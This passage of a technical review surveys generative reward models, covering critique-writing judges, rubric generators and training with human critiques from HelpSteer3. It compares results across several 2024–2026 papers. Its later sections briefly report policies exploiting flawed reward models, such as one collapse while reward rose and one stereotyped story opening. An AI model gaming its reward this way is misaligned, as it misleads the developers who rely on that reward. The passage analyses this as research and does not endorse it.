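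$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,\hat c_+)-r(x,y_-,\hat c_-)\big)-\lambda\big[\log p(\hat c_+\mid x,y_+)+\log p(\hat c_-\mid x,y_-)\big]$$

The bracketed term keeps the model able to write critiques. Llama 3.1 405B also produced the preference labels, so the only human input to this training set was what the models had already learned from people.

Ankner and colleagues compared reward models that write critiques with classic scalar reward models trained on the same labels. They also tried training the scoring layer on the teacher's critiques instead of the model's own. The table shows the difference from the classic model in percentage points. "Best of 16" is the win rate on Arena Hard when the reward model picks one of sixteen answers. The second-row figures for Best of 16 and RewardBench are the reported gains minus the reported losses.

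| Critiques used to train the scoring layer | RewardBench, 8B | RewardBench, 70B | Best of 16, 8B | Best of 16, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | +4.65 | +5.84 | +1.84 | +0.89 |
| The teacher's | −0.95 | +2.81 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

The teacher's critiques were presumably better, but training on them made three of the four results worse than using no critique. A scoring layer trained on reliable critiques learns to rely on them heavily, but after training it gets the less reliable critiques that its own model writes. Training on the model's own critiques lets the layer learn how much to rely on them.

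Part of the gain may have come from the teacher, Llama 3.1 405B. The classic models were trained only on its labels, while the others were also trained on its critiques. Testing a model that was trained on the critiques but gave its score without writing one would show how much writing a critique contributes.

The researchers averaged the scores from up to sixteen critiques of each answer, but this rarely helped. Accuracy rose by at most 0.7 points on reasoning questions and not at all on most others. The gain came from answers of one or two sentences, and on longer answers accuracy fell after eight critiques. As with votes among raters, averaging can't remove an error that most of the critiques share.

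### Keeping critiques that agree with the label

A developer with one of the strongest models has no stronger model whose critiques it can imitate. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses preference labels, which show the preferred answer in each pair, to select from the model's own critiques. Its method, Critic-RM, has the model write several critiques of each answer, each with a grade from 1 to 10, and keeps a pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average grade. The critiques of a pair that passes can still be poor, so the model then either summarises them or grades them and keeps the best.

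The reward model is again a scalar one that reads its own critique. Its loss combines the critique-writing loss $\ell_c$ and the preference loss $\ell_r$:

$$\lambda(t)\,\ell_c+\big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\ell_r$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ is 1 until the last pass through the data, when it falls steadily. The model therefore learns only to write critiques until that pass, when it learns to score answers. The two tasks need different amounts of training because a model benefits from many varied critiques but tends to overfit to preference labels after one pass. Yu and colleagues report accuracy 3.7–7.3% higher than that of standard reward models and language model judges.

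The filter also makes the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose the rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and the model's grades pick it 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 70% of pairs, and the label is right for 95% of those. But the rater was right on 57% of the discarded pairs, and those are the ones that could have taught the model something it didn't know. If the model and the rater both favour long answers, the filter will keep labels that reward length.

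### Reasons written for an existing label

The critic in Critic-RM gives its grades without seeing the label. An approach that needs less computation is to show a model a labelled pair and have it explain the label. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method to build its training data. The data began as 20,000 instructions with five answers each, already graded from 1 to 5. Any two of the five answers make a pair whose label follows from the grades, which gives ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in all. GPT-4 then described what the two answers in each pair had in common and how they differed. The resulting judge writes such a comparison before its verdict, and it agreed with human choices more often than other open judges did. Kim and colleagues compared it with models trained in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the written comparisons.

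A model's explanation of a rater's choice can add knowledge about the answers but not about the rater. Suppose a rater chose summary A because it was shorter. A model asked to justify the choice may point out that B gets the closure time wrong by eighteen months. That wasn't the rater's reason, so the explanation is a rationalisation, but it is true and useful for training. Had the rater chosen B, the same model could have praised its account of the vote. That praise would also be true, but it would teach the reward model that covering the vote well matters more than getting the closure time right.

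A critic's agreement with the rater is better evidence when the critic hasn't seen the label. In the filter example, such agreement raises the chance that the label is right from 84% to 95%. A critic told to defend the label always agrees, so its agreement leaves the chance at 84%. Developers could test for empty rationalisation by asking for a defence of each answer in turn. If a reader with the article finds both equally convincing, the defences don't help to choose between the answers.

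### Training on the verdict

A model can learn which written reasons lead to correct verdicts instead of imitating them. For each labelled pair, it samples several critiques that each end in a verdict. A critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then makes the critiques that reached correct verdicts more probable.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared this with imitation in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their judges, which started from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, had to pick the better of two stories.

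| Training of the judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| Imitating its own reasoning that reached the right verdict (a method called STaR) | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model | 64.7% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 83.2% |

Selecting the model's own reasons by whether they agreed with the label gained less than one point here. The researchers tried only one recipe of each kind, so imitation might do better with more tuning, but a gap of almost twenty points is large.

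They also gave a bonus to judges whose verdicts didn't depend on which story came first, but it had no effect. If most of a judge's verdicts were right in both orders, the bonus doubled the reward of every correct critique in the group, and GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the standard deviation.

A reward model that guesses between two possible verdicts earns the reward half the time, so *EnGRICH* (2026) and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also compare the model's critiques with human critiques. Wrong labels are also a problem because they reward critiques that argue for the worse answer.

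DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are two well-known reward models trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM as a reward model for many kinds of task that writes its own scoring principles. RM-R1 writes out its reasoning before choosing between two answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across ten tests, the versions of RM-R1 built on Qwen2.5 averaged 61.7 with 7 billion parameters, 69.9 with 14 billion and 73.3 with 32 billion.

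### Rubrics written before reading the answers

Xu, Liu and colleagues built Rubric-ARM, a reward model made up of two models with 8 billion parameters each. The rubric generator reads only the prompt and writes a list of criteria. For the pool story, these might include a firm rule that the summary must say the closure lasts eighteen months, and a softer one that it should read smoothly. The judge reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, checks each criterion and gives a verdict. Because the generator never sees the answers, it can't tailor the criteria to favour one of them.

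After both models have learned to imitate existing rubrics and judgements, they are trained in turns with GRPO. The judge gets a reward of 1 for matching the preference label, plus a reward for going through every criterion in the required format. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the judge reaches the right verdict using the generator's rubric, and no one grades the rubric directly.

The judge goes first because its training signal is less noisy. With the rubric fixed, the variance of its gradient is

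$$p(1-p)\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct verdict and $u$ is the gradient of the verdict's log-probability. The generator's gradient varies for the same reason and also because different rubrics lead to different chances of success.

| Version | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and judge | 58.9 |
| Rubric-RM, which learns by imitation only | 70.1 |
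| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, with the generator trained first | 72.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, without the format reward | 72.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority of five judgements | 76.2 |

One test of precise instruction following accounts for about three quarters of the effect that the training order and the format reward each have on the average score. The full version scored 41.9 on that test, and the two altered versions scored 24.4 and 25.6. Taking a vote across five judgements shrinks the average differences to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

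The closest thing to a comparison of judging with and without rubrics uses commercial models that had no special training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 64.9 when it judged directly and 71.3 when GPT-4.1 mini first wrote a rubric. The rubric helped most with precise instructions, where it raised accuracy from 13.2 to 42.5, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6 to 79.6. A list of requirements suits prompts that state requirements, but on other prompts it can distract a judge from the overall impression. GPT-4.1 mini also added its own knowledge, so the rubric format may explain only part of the average gain.

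### Scalar and generative models compared

The gains from 2024 were measured against scalar models that had only a few thousand labels or came from the same laboratory, and scalar models have since improved. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), which combines the two approaches, lists average scores on three benchmarks for two scalar models in the Skywork series. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 76.0, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 83.2. The newer model doesn't write critiques, but its 7.2-point improvement is larger than the one Ankner and colleagues got by adding them, though on different benchmarks.

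In *RMGAP*, the same newer Skywork model matched Qwen3-235B's rankings with about a thirtieth of the parameters. Skywork, a scalar model, also picked the best answer from a list 49.2% of the time, compared with 49.3% for Qwen3-235B, a generative judge. However, Qwen3-235B had no training as a reward model, so the result shows what preference training can do without critiques but doesn't show whether adding critiques would help.

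Size seems to matter more for reward models that write critiques than for scalar ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scalar models gained little from going up to 70 billion, whereas generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. A small model may not know enough to write a useful critique, as the harmful critiques from LLaMA 2 7B Chat also suggest.

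Long reasoning doesn't always make up for missing training data. In Gehrmann's test of whether articles supported their summaries, a smaller model fine-tuned on human labels for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements. None of the general-purpose language models exceeded 0.50, even when allowed to reason at length. The labels may reflect labelers' habits that only a model trained on them can reproduce, but a developer who wants to predict such labels would still do better with the smaller model.

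None of these comparisons gives both kinds of model equal data and equal computation. Ankner and colleagues gave both kinds the same preference labels, and their 8-billion-parameter model with critiques beat the 70-billion-parameter classic model on chat and safety. If a critique adds 40% to the arithmetic, the smaller model needs about a sixth as much as the larger one for each answer, so critiques were a better use of computation than a larger model in those two categories. This calculation leaves out the wait for the critique and the computation used by the teacher.

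Costs rise further when a generative model can only compare answers. A scalar model scores a group of $m$ answers in $m$ passes, while comparing every pair takes

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

judgements, each with its own critique. Sixteen answers need 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *RRC* (2026) reduces the number by comparing each answer only with a few fixed ones, so sixteen answers and two fixed ones need 32 comparisons. Xu, Liu and colleagues use a single reference answer, which the policy writes by always choosing the most probable token. Each new answer earns half a point for each order in which it beats the reference.

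### Better verdicts and better policies

A reward model's benchmark accuracy does not reliably predict how well it will train a policy. In Ankner and colleagues' experiment, critiques raised accuracy more for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one (5.84 points against 4.65), but improved the larger model's choice among sixteen answers less (0.89 against 1.84). Ye and colleagues did not train a policy.

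Xu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimization on pairs of answers labelled by different reward models, and their results favour written rubrics. IFEval and InfoBench test how well a model follows instructions, and the last column averages its results on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval.

| Source of the labels | IFEval | InfoBench | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
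| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 41.0 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 76.0 | 82.0 | 47.9 |
| ArmoRM (scalar) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 43.2 |
| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 48.6 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 51.7 |

Both scalar reward models made the policy slightly worse on IFEval, which checks explicit requirements such as a word limit, while the rubrics made it better. In a separate test with GRPO, training with Rubric-ARM raised the policy's average from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1. But the scalar models date from 2024 and learned from different data, and many of the baseline scores come from earlier papers. The table compares complete systems, so it can't show how well a scalar model trained on Rubric-ARM's data would do.

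Raychev and colleagues ran a closer comparison and got the opposite result. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the gold evaluator, to predict which of two stories Reddit users had voted higher, and it was right 79% of the time. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges of five sizes. One kind of judge reasoned before giving a verdict and was trained with GRPO, while the other was trained by ordinary fine-tuning to output only the letter of the better story. They used each judge to train policies online, on new pairs of stories from the current policy, and the gold evaluator compared the resulting policies.

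The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size, but the judges that gave only a verdict trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. At their peaks, the policies trained by the verdict-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was larger than chance variation in the sampled comparisons would explain. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 for those trained by the verdict-only judges.

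Higher accuracy didn't produce a better policy even within one training run. A reasoning judge saved after 250 steps was 79.2% accurate, but it trained a better policy than one saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate. Accuracy counts every error on a fixed set of pairs equally, whereas training pushes a policy toward the errors that raise its reward. A judge that is wrong 20% of the time at random may do less damage than one that is wrong 17% of the time but always overrates stories with a dramatic first line. Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning that fits the training pairs may become unreliable on the policy's new stories, but they didn't test this.

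Larger judges were a more dependable way to improve the policy. When the judges gave only verdicts, the peak rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,488 to 1,549 to 1,719 as the judge grew from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters. With reasoning judges, the policy reached 1,507 using the 8-billion-parameter judge but only 1,451 using the larger one.

The gold evaluator may have tilted the result, because it also gives only a verdict and belongs to the same family as the judges, so it may share biases with the ones that don't reason. When a different, larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with a judge that doesn't reason 42 times, which shows no clear preference. The training methods differed as well as the format, and no person read the stories to compare their quality. In one setting, the policy trained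 with the verdict-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at its best point.

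## Reward models trained on critiques written by people

Raters who prefer one summary to another can usually say why. If they write down their reasons, developers can check a reward model's critiques against those reasons, rather than checking only its verdicts. Four papers from 2026 describe reward models trained this way, all with human critiques from the same dataset, HelpSteer3.

### What the HelpSteer3 critiques contain

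HelpSteer3 (2025) follows the Nvidia preference data that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used. Each record contains a prompt, two answers, a preference label and the annotators' reasons in their own words. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the annotators as experts and the data as covering general conversation, code, science and technology, and tasks in several languages. Several people review each pair of answers, and the majority preference becomes the label.

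One prompt asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress. The raters preferred answer B, although it leaves out the idea of playing in advance. They criticized answer A for omitting the name Tips, exceeding the character limit and using hashtags, which they said don't belong in such advertisements. These four criticisms justify a preference and weren't written as instructions for a revision. But an editor could act on all of them, so they are closer to actionable feedback than "B is better" is.

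Critiques written as free text are hard to compare with a model's, so Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 break each one into separate points, leaving out repetition and general remarks without evidence. They read 93 of the results and found them faithful to the originals. For their test set they kept only critiques with three to seven points, because those with more or fewer were often poor.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

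OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose answer B in the advertising example. Three of o3's reasons matched points on the human list of four, while none of o3-mini's did. o3-mini praised B for its emoji, clear labels and heading "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters in either answer. An outcome reward would give the two critiques the same score.

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured "rationale consistency", the average share of human points that a model finds. They allowed each of 19 models five reasons per pair, and each reason could match at most one human point. Even the best models reached only about 0.4, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 although its verdicts were about as accurate. The limit explains a little of the shortfall, since a model can match at most five points on a list of seven. The team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but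 AI safety researchers normally use that term for a model that hides its aims, and nothing in the advertising example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which introduces a method called RM-NLHF, measures the same problem differently. A language model picks out the core arguments in the human critique and in the reward model's critique, meaning reasons strong enough to settle the choice by themselves. Precision $P$ is the share of the reward model's core arguments that the human also made, and recall $R$ is the share of the human's that the reward model made. The two combine into

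$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and a critique counts as flawed if its $F_1$ is 0.5 or less. By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 came with a flawed critique. The rate was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, the same models almost never reached a right answer by invalid reasoning, because a lucky guess is much less likely there than in a choice between two answers.

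The rate depends heavily on who sets the standard. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro combine the human reviews of each HelpSteer3 pair into one reference explanation, then judge whether a model's critique captured the main reason in that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques missed it in 12.4% of its correct verdicts, less than half the rate that the RM-NLHF researchers found. RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, missed it in 59.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it had written the reference explanations and also judged the critiques.

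Both tests measure agreement with a reference, but a critique can be sound without agreeing. For example, if a rater chose summary A of the pool story only because it was shorter, a critique that pointed out B's mistake about the closure would count as flawed.

The RM-NLHF researchers tested their measure on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini agreed with the hand label 49% of the time when it judged a critique from only the prompt and the two answers, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's core arguments with the human critique. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rose from 73% to 92%. So the human critiques contained something that these models didn't work out on their own. However, with only 49 cases, the standard error on the 86% is about five points. The second method would also have had an advantage if the people who assigned the labels had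 the same human critiques in mind.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

RM-NLHF adds a bonus to the outcome reward. With $\hat l$ for the model's verdict and $l$ for the label, the reward for a critique in the required format is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat l \ne l \\ 1 + \lambda\,R_{\text{process}} & \text{if } \hat l = l \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 if the critique's $F_1$ with the human critique exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. A critique in the wrong format gets −1.

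Suppose a reward model writes four critiques of the pool summaries, and a person has pointed out that B gets the closure wrong. In one critique, the model names that error and chooses A. In two, it chooses A because it reads more smoothly, and in the last it chooses B. Under an outcome reward, the first three critiques each have a GRPO advantage of 0.58. With a bonus of 0.5 for naming the error, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0, so the first critique's advantage rises to 1.15 and the advantage of each critique about style falls to 0.23. Training still makes the critiques about style more probable, but much less so than the one that names the error. If the model had chosen A in all four, the outcome reward alone would give every critique an advantage of zero, while the bonus would still favor the one that names the error.

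A critique with a wrong verdict gets no bonus, however many of the human critique's points it contains. When the researchers dropped this rule, the model's agreement with human critiques stopped rising in later training and sometimes fell. When they used recall instead of $F_1$, the model learned to list as many faults as possible, which made it more likely to match the human's. With $F_1$, it eventually learned to repeat one good point. They stopped this by having the model that compares critiques check for repetition first and give repetitive critiques a score of zero.

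The method of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which later work calls RC-GRPO, multiplies the two parts of the reward instead of adding them. The reward model lists its reasons in order of importance, and a matching procedure pairs them with the human points. If the verdict is right, the reward is the average precision

$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k\;\mathbb{I}(k)$$

where $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the $k$-th reason matches one of them, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. With four human points and matches in first, third and fourth place, the reward is $(1+\tfrac23+\tfrac34)/4 \approx 0.60$. If the same three matches come first, it is 0.75, and if two unmatched reasons precede them, it is 0.36. The model therefore gains by putting the decisive reasons at the top. But an extra reason at the end of the list can never lower the reward, and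 the researchers don't limit the length of the list in training, so the formula keeps some of the weakness that the RM-NLHF researchers found in recall.

Lai and colleagues use an all-or-nothing version in which a critique earns 1 only if its verdict is right and a judging model finds that the critique's reasoning matches the reference explanation.

| Method | Wrong verdict | Right verdict, none of the reference's reasons | Right verdict, all of the reference's reasons |
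|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RM-NLHF | 0 | 1 | $1+\lambda$ |
| RC-GRPO | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R-Align | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying gives a lucky guess no reward. But when none of the sampled critiques contains a human reason, right and wrong verdicts both earn zero, so the model learns nothing from the label. Adding a bonus lets the model learn from the label in such cases, though it still rewards guesses.

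Wang, Liu and colleagues chose tests on which RC-GRPO scored 87.1% (RM-Bench) and 82.0% (JudgeBench), three and seven points more than training on verdicts alone. Rationale consistency fell during verdict-only training and was 25%, compared with 37% for RC-GRPO. Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, as the share of right verdicts with unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their own method lowered it to 29.2%.

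### Predicting the bonus where nobody wrote a critique

Most preference data has no critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had critiques, all from HelpSteer3. For the rest, the researchers trained a second model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward.

The MetaRM is a copy of the reward model that outputs a single number. It learns from the HelpSteer3 pairs to predict the full reward, between 0 and $1+\lambda$, from the prompt, both answers and the reward model's critique. On a pair without a human critique, the developer checks the verdict against the label as usual. If the verdict is right, the bonus is the amount by which the MetaRM's prediction exceeds 1, so a prediction of 1.3 adds 0.3.

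A MetaRM trained only once becomes less accurate, because the reward model's critiques change during training. The researchers therefore updated it on fresh HelpSteer3 critiques at every step, just before it scored the other pairs. To test this, they split HelpSteer3 in half and hid the human critiques for one half. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two base models.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 8B |
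|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| MetaRM trained once | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| MetaRM updated at every step | 55.5% | 63.6% |

Giving the bonus on only half of the data worked worse than never giving it. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the two reward scales. A developer who adds a few thousand critiques to a large set of labels therefore can't just give the bonus where critiques exist. The updated MetaRM did about as well as having human critiques for both halves, but both halves came from the same dataset, which made the prediction easier than it would be on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

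The paper's main test of the bonus contains an averaging error. It reports an average score of 0.6481 for the full 7-billion-parameter model and 0.6158 for the version without the bonus, a gap of more than three points. But the first average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks, on which the full model did poorly, and the second includes it.

| Version of the 7B model | Average as printed | Average over all seven |
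|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.648 | 0.634 |
| Without the bonus | 0.616 | 0.616 |
| With the bonus for wrong verdicts too | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| With the MetaRM also trained on pairs without critiques | 0.633 | 0.633 |

The bonus therefore adds 1.9 points instead of 3.2, though it helped on all seven benchmarks. The seven-benchmark results also give little support to the researchers' argument that HelpSteer3 covers enough ground to train the MetaRM without other data. They argue this because adding other data lowered the score, but over seven benchmarks it fell by only 0.1 points, which shows at most that the other data didn't help.

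The same error affects the comparison with earlier models. RM-R1, built on the same 7-billion-parameter base, averages 0.576, so the full model leads it by 5.8 points. The version without the bonus leads it by 4.0 points, so about two thirds of the advantage comes from the training data and other differences rather than from critiques.

The bonus did change the reward model's wording. On the HelpSteer3 validation set, its critiques contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a model trained on verdicts alone. The critiques from the model trained with the bonus used words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Training with the bonus took 26% longer per step than training on verdicts alone, or 17% longer for a model with 32 billion parameters.

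### Turning critiques into checklists

RM-NLHF reduces a whole human critique to one bit, whether the model's critique resembles it or not. *EnGRICH* keeps more of the content by turning each critique into a short list of keypoints. One model, the rubric generator, writes up to five keypoints after reading the prompt and the two answers. A second, the verifier, compares the reward model's critique with each keypoint and labels it as a match, missing or incorrect. With $m$ matches, $u$ missing keypoints and $e$ incorrect ones, the critique's score is

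$$\text{Keypoint-F1} = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

A list of keypoints for the two pool summaries might read: (1) B gives the closure as three years, but the article says eighteen months; (2) A gives the closure correctly; (3) B reports the vote of seven to four; (4) A leaves out the vote. Suppose the reward model writes, "A gives the right closure, eighteen months. It omits the vote, but B misreports the vote as six to five." The critique matches the second and fourth keypoints, gets the third wrong and misses the first. Its score is $4/(4+1+2)$, or 0.57. If the model had said nothing about B's report of the vote, the score would be $4/6$, or 0.67, because a missing keypoint lowers the score less than an incorrect one. If it had described B's report correctly, the score would be $6/7$, or 0.86.

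The formula counts only mistakes about keypoints on the list. If the critique also included a false claim that B misspelled the town's name, and no keypoint mentioned the spelling, the formula would not penalize it.

The reward has the same form as in RM-NLHF, with half the Keypoint-F1 as the bonus, so the first critique above gets a reward of 1.29 if its verdict is A. *EnGRICH* subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't magnify small differences between critiques as ordinary GRPO can.

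The keypoints are also used when all eight of the model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong answer and get equal scores. The model then rewrites one attempt with the keypoints and the verifier's labels in its prompt. The model isn't told that its verdict was wrong, so it can't just switch to the other answer. If the new verdict is right, the rewritten attempt replaces the old one, and training treats it as though the model had written it from the original prompt. Song and colleagues' self-distillation works in much the same way. If the rewritten attempt earns 1.3, its advantage is 1.14 and each of the other seven has −0.16.

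The training data consists of 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of them with HelpSteer3 critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model, first converts the human critiques into reference lists, and the rubric generator learns to write similar lists without seeing the critiques. During the main training, the generator continues to learn. It writes several lists $\mathcal{E}_g$ for each pair, and each list earns the average of

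$$\log\sigma\big(q(\mathcal{E}_g,C_i)-q(\mathcal{E}_g,C_j)\big)$$

over pairs of critiques in which $C_i$ should rank above $C_j$, where $q$ is Keypoint-F1. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, a critique with the right verdict should rank above one with the wrong verdict. On the other 12,000, critiques with the same verdict should also rank in the order that the human-derived list puts them in.

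After training, the reward model works alone. The table compares its average score on seven benchmarks with those of several alternatives that the same researchers trained on the same pairs.

| Training | Pairs used | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 60,000 | 65.93 | 67.44 |
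| RC-GRPO | 12,000 | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.22 | 70.32 |

*EnGRICH* beat verdict-only training by about three points with both base models and scored higher on all seven benchmarks. RM-NLHF gained 0.3 points with one base model and lost 0.2 with the other, compared with a 1.9-point gain in its own paper. That paper used three times as many critiques and started from models that reason at length before answering. Researchers may also tune a rival method less carefully than their own. RC-GRPO can use only pairs with a human critique, so it trained on a fifth of the pairs, but it still came close to verdict-only training. Perhaps each critique taught the model as much as several labels, or perhaps the additional 48,000 labels added little. A verdict-only run on the same 12,000 pairs would have shown which explanation was right.

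Training the models to copy the human critiques word for word was the least reliable way to use them. It lowered Qwen's average by 1.5 points and raised Gemma's by 2.1. Qwen's scores fell most on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, which include mathematics and code. This may be because raters write down their conclusions but leave out the checking that led to them. A model that imitates "B's closure is wrong" may learn to make such statements without first comparing the figures.

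### How much the human text adds

*EnGRICH* gained its three points from a combination of human critiques, a strong teacher model, preference labels and several new training steps. Its experiments with parts removed show which of these mattered, once the scores are averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Rubric generator frozen once it has learned from human critiques | 66.24 | 66.68 |
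| Keypoints used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.19 | 67.36 |
| No Keypoint-F1 bonus | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| No rewriting of failed attempts | 68.26 | 69.29 |
| Full EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In the second row, the rubric generator is trained only on 12,000 human critiques. The reward model then scores 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training with Qwen and 0.8 points lower with Gemma. Training the generator further adds 3.0 points with Qwen and 3.6 with Gemma. Four fifths of the pairs in that later training have only preference labels, so the generator may partly be learning which keypoints go with correct verdicts, as the generator in Rubric-ARM does without any human critiques. It may also need the human critiques as a starting point, and this table can't separate the two explanations.

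*EnGRICH* also compares training with 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques while keeping all 60,000 labels. The researchers report that benchmark scores and the quality of the critiques and keypoint lists all improve as the number of human critiques rises, and that even a small number helps.

These runs come closest to measuring the value of human text, but they also include work by Qwen3.7-Max, which writes the reference keypoint lists from the human critiques and supplies the labels used to train the verifier. In the run with no critiques, the generator and verifier receive none of this material and start as ordinary copies of the base model. Moving from 0 to 3,000 critiques therefore adds both human text and Qwen3.7-Max's work, and each further critique adds more of both. The verifier barely improved as critiques were added, so most of the combined effect must come through the keypoint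 lists. A cleaner experiment would have Qwen3.7-Max write the same number of lists from the prompt, the answers and the label, without the human critique.

*R-Align* gives some idea of what such an experiment might find. Lai and colleagues had human critiques only for the HelpSteer3 pairs, so Gemini 3 Pro wrote an explanation for each existing label. Compared with verdict-only training, their method raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model by 0.8 points on HelpSteer3 and 3.9 on RewardBench 2, with no change on a third benchmark. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the changes were 0.2, 0.6 and −0.1 points. The share of right verdicts with unsound reasons changed much more, falling by 4 to 19 points across the six comparisons. However, Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the training explanations and the test references and judged the results, so a reward model that had only learned to argue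 like Gemini 3 Pro would do well on that measure.

The bonus in RM-NLHF gives a cleaner estimate because GPT-5 mini only compares critiques there and doesn't write any, though it still decides which human arguments count as core. By that estimate, 36,255 human critiques and the MetaRM trained on them added 1.9 points to the score of a 7-billion-parameter model that already had 164,062 labels. But nobody has tested critiques written by a strong model in the same procedure, and the RM-NLHF paper says that supervision from human critiques may be unnecessary.

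Whether the gain justifies the cost depends on whether developers would collect the critiques anyway. At the earlier example prices of $2.00 for a comment and $0.75 for a ranking, 12,000 critiques cost as much as 32,000 more rankings, and none of the four papers tests what those rankings would have added. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that the critiques are nearly free, because developers already ask annotators to explain their choices, so that they choose more carefully. If so, a developer who trains only on the rankings is discarding data already paid for.

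Human critiques also reflect the limits of the people who wrote them. The RM-NLHF paper warns that HelpSteer3's critiques may not suit groups with different regional or cultural preferences. A reward model that earns a bonus for giving the same reasons as HelpSteer3's annotators will learn any preference they share and express it more convincingly.

### Policies trained with these reward models

Lai and colleagues compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose verdicts scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train a policy with 8 billion parameters, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On independent tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. This is consistent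 with policies learning to exploit bad reasons, but the two reward models also differ in size and training, and two cases can't establish the cause. Lai and colleagues report that their own method produced better policies in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks.

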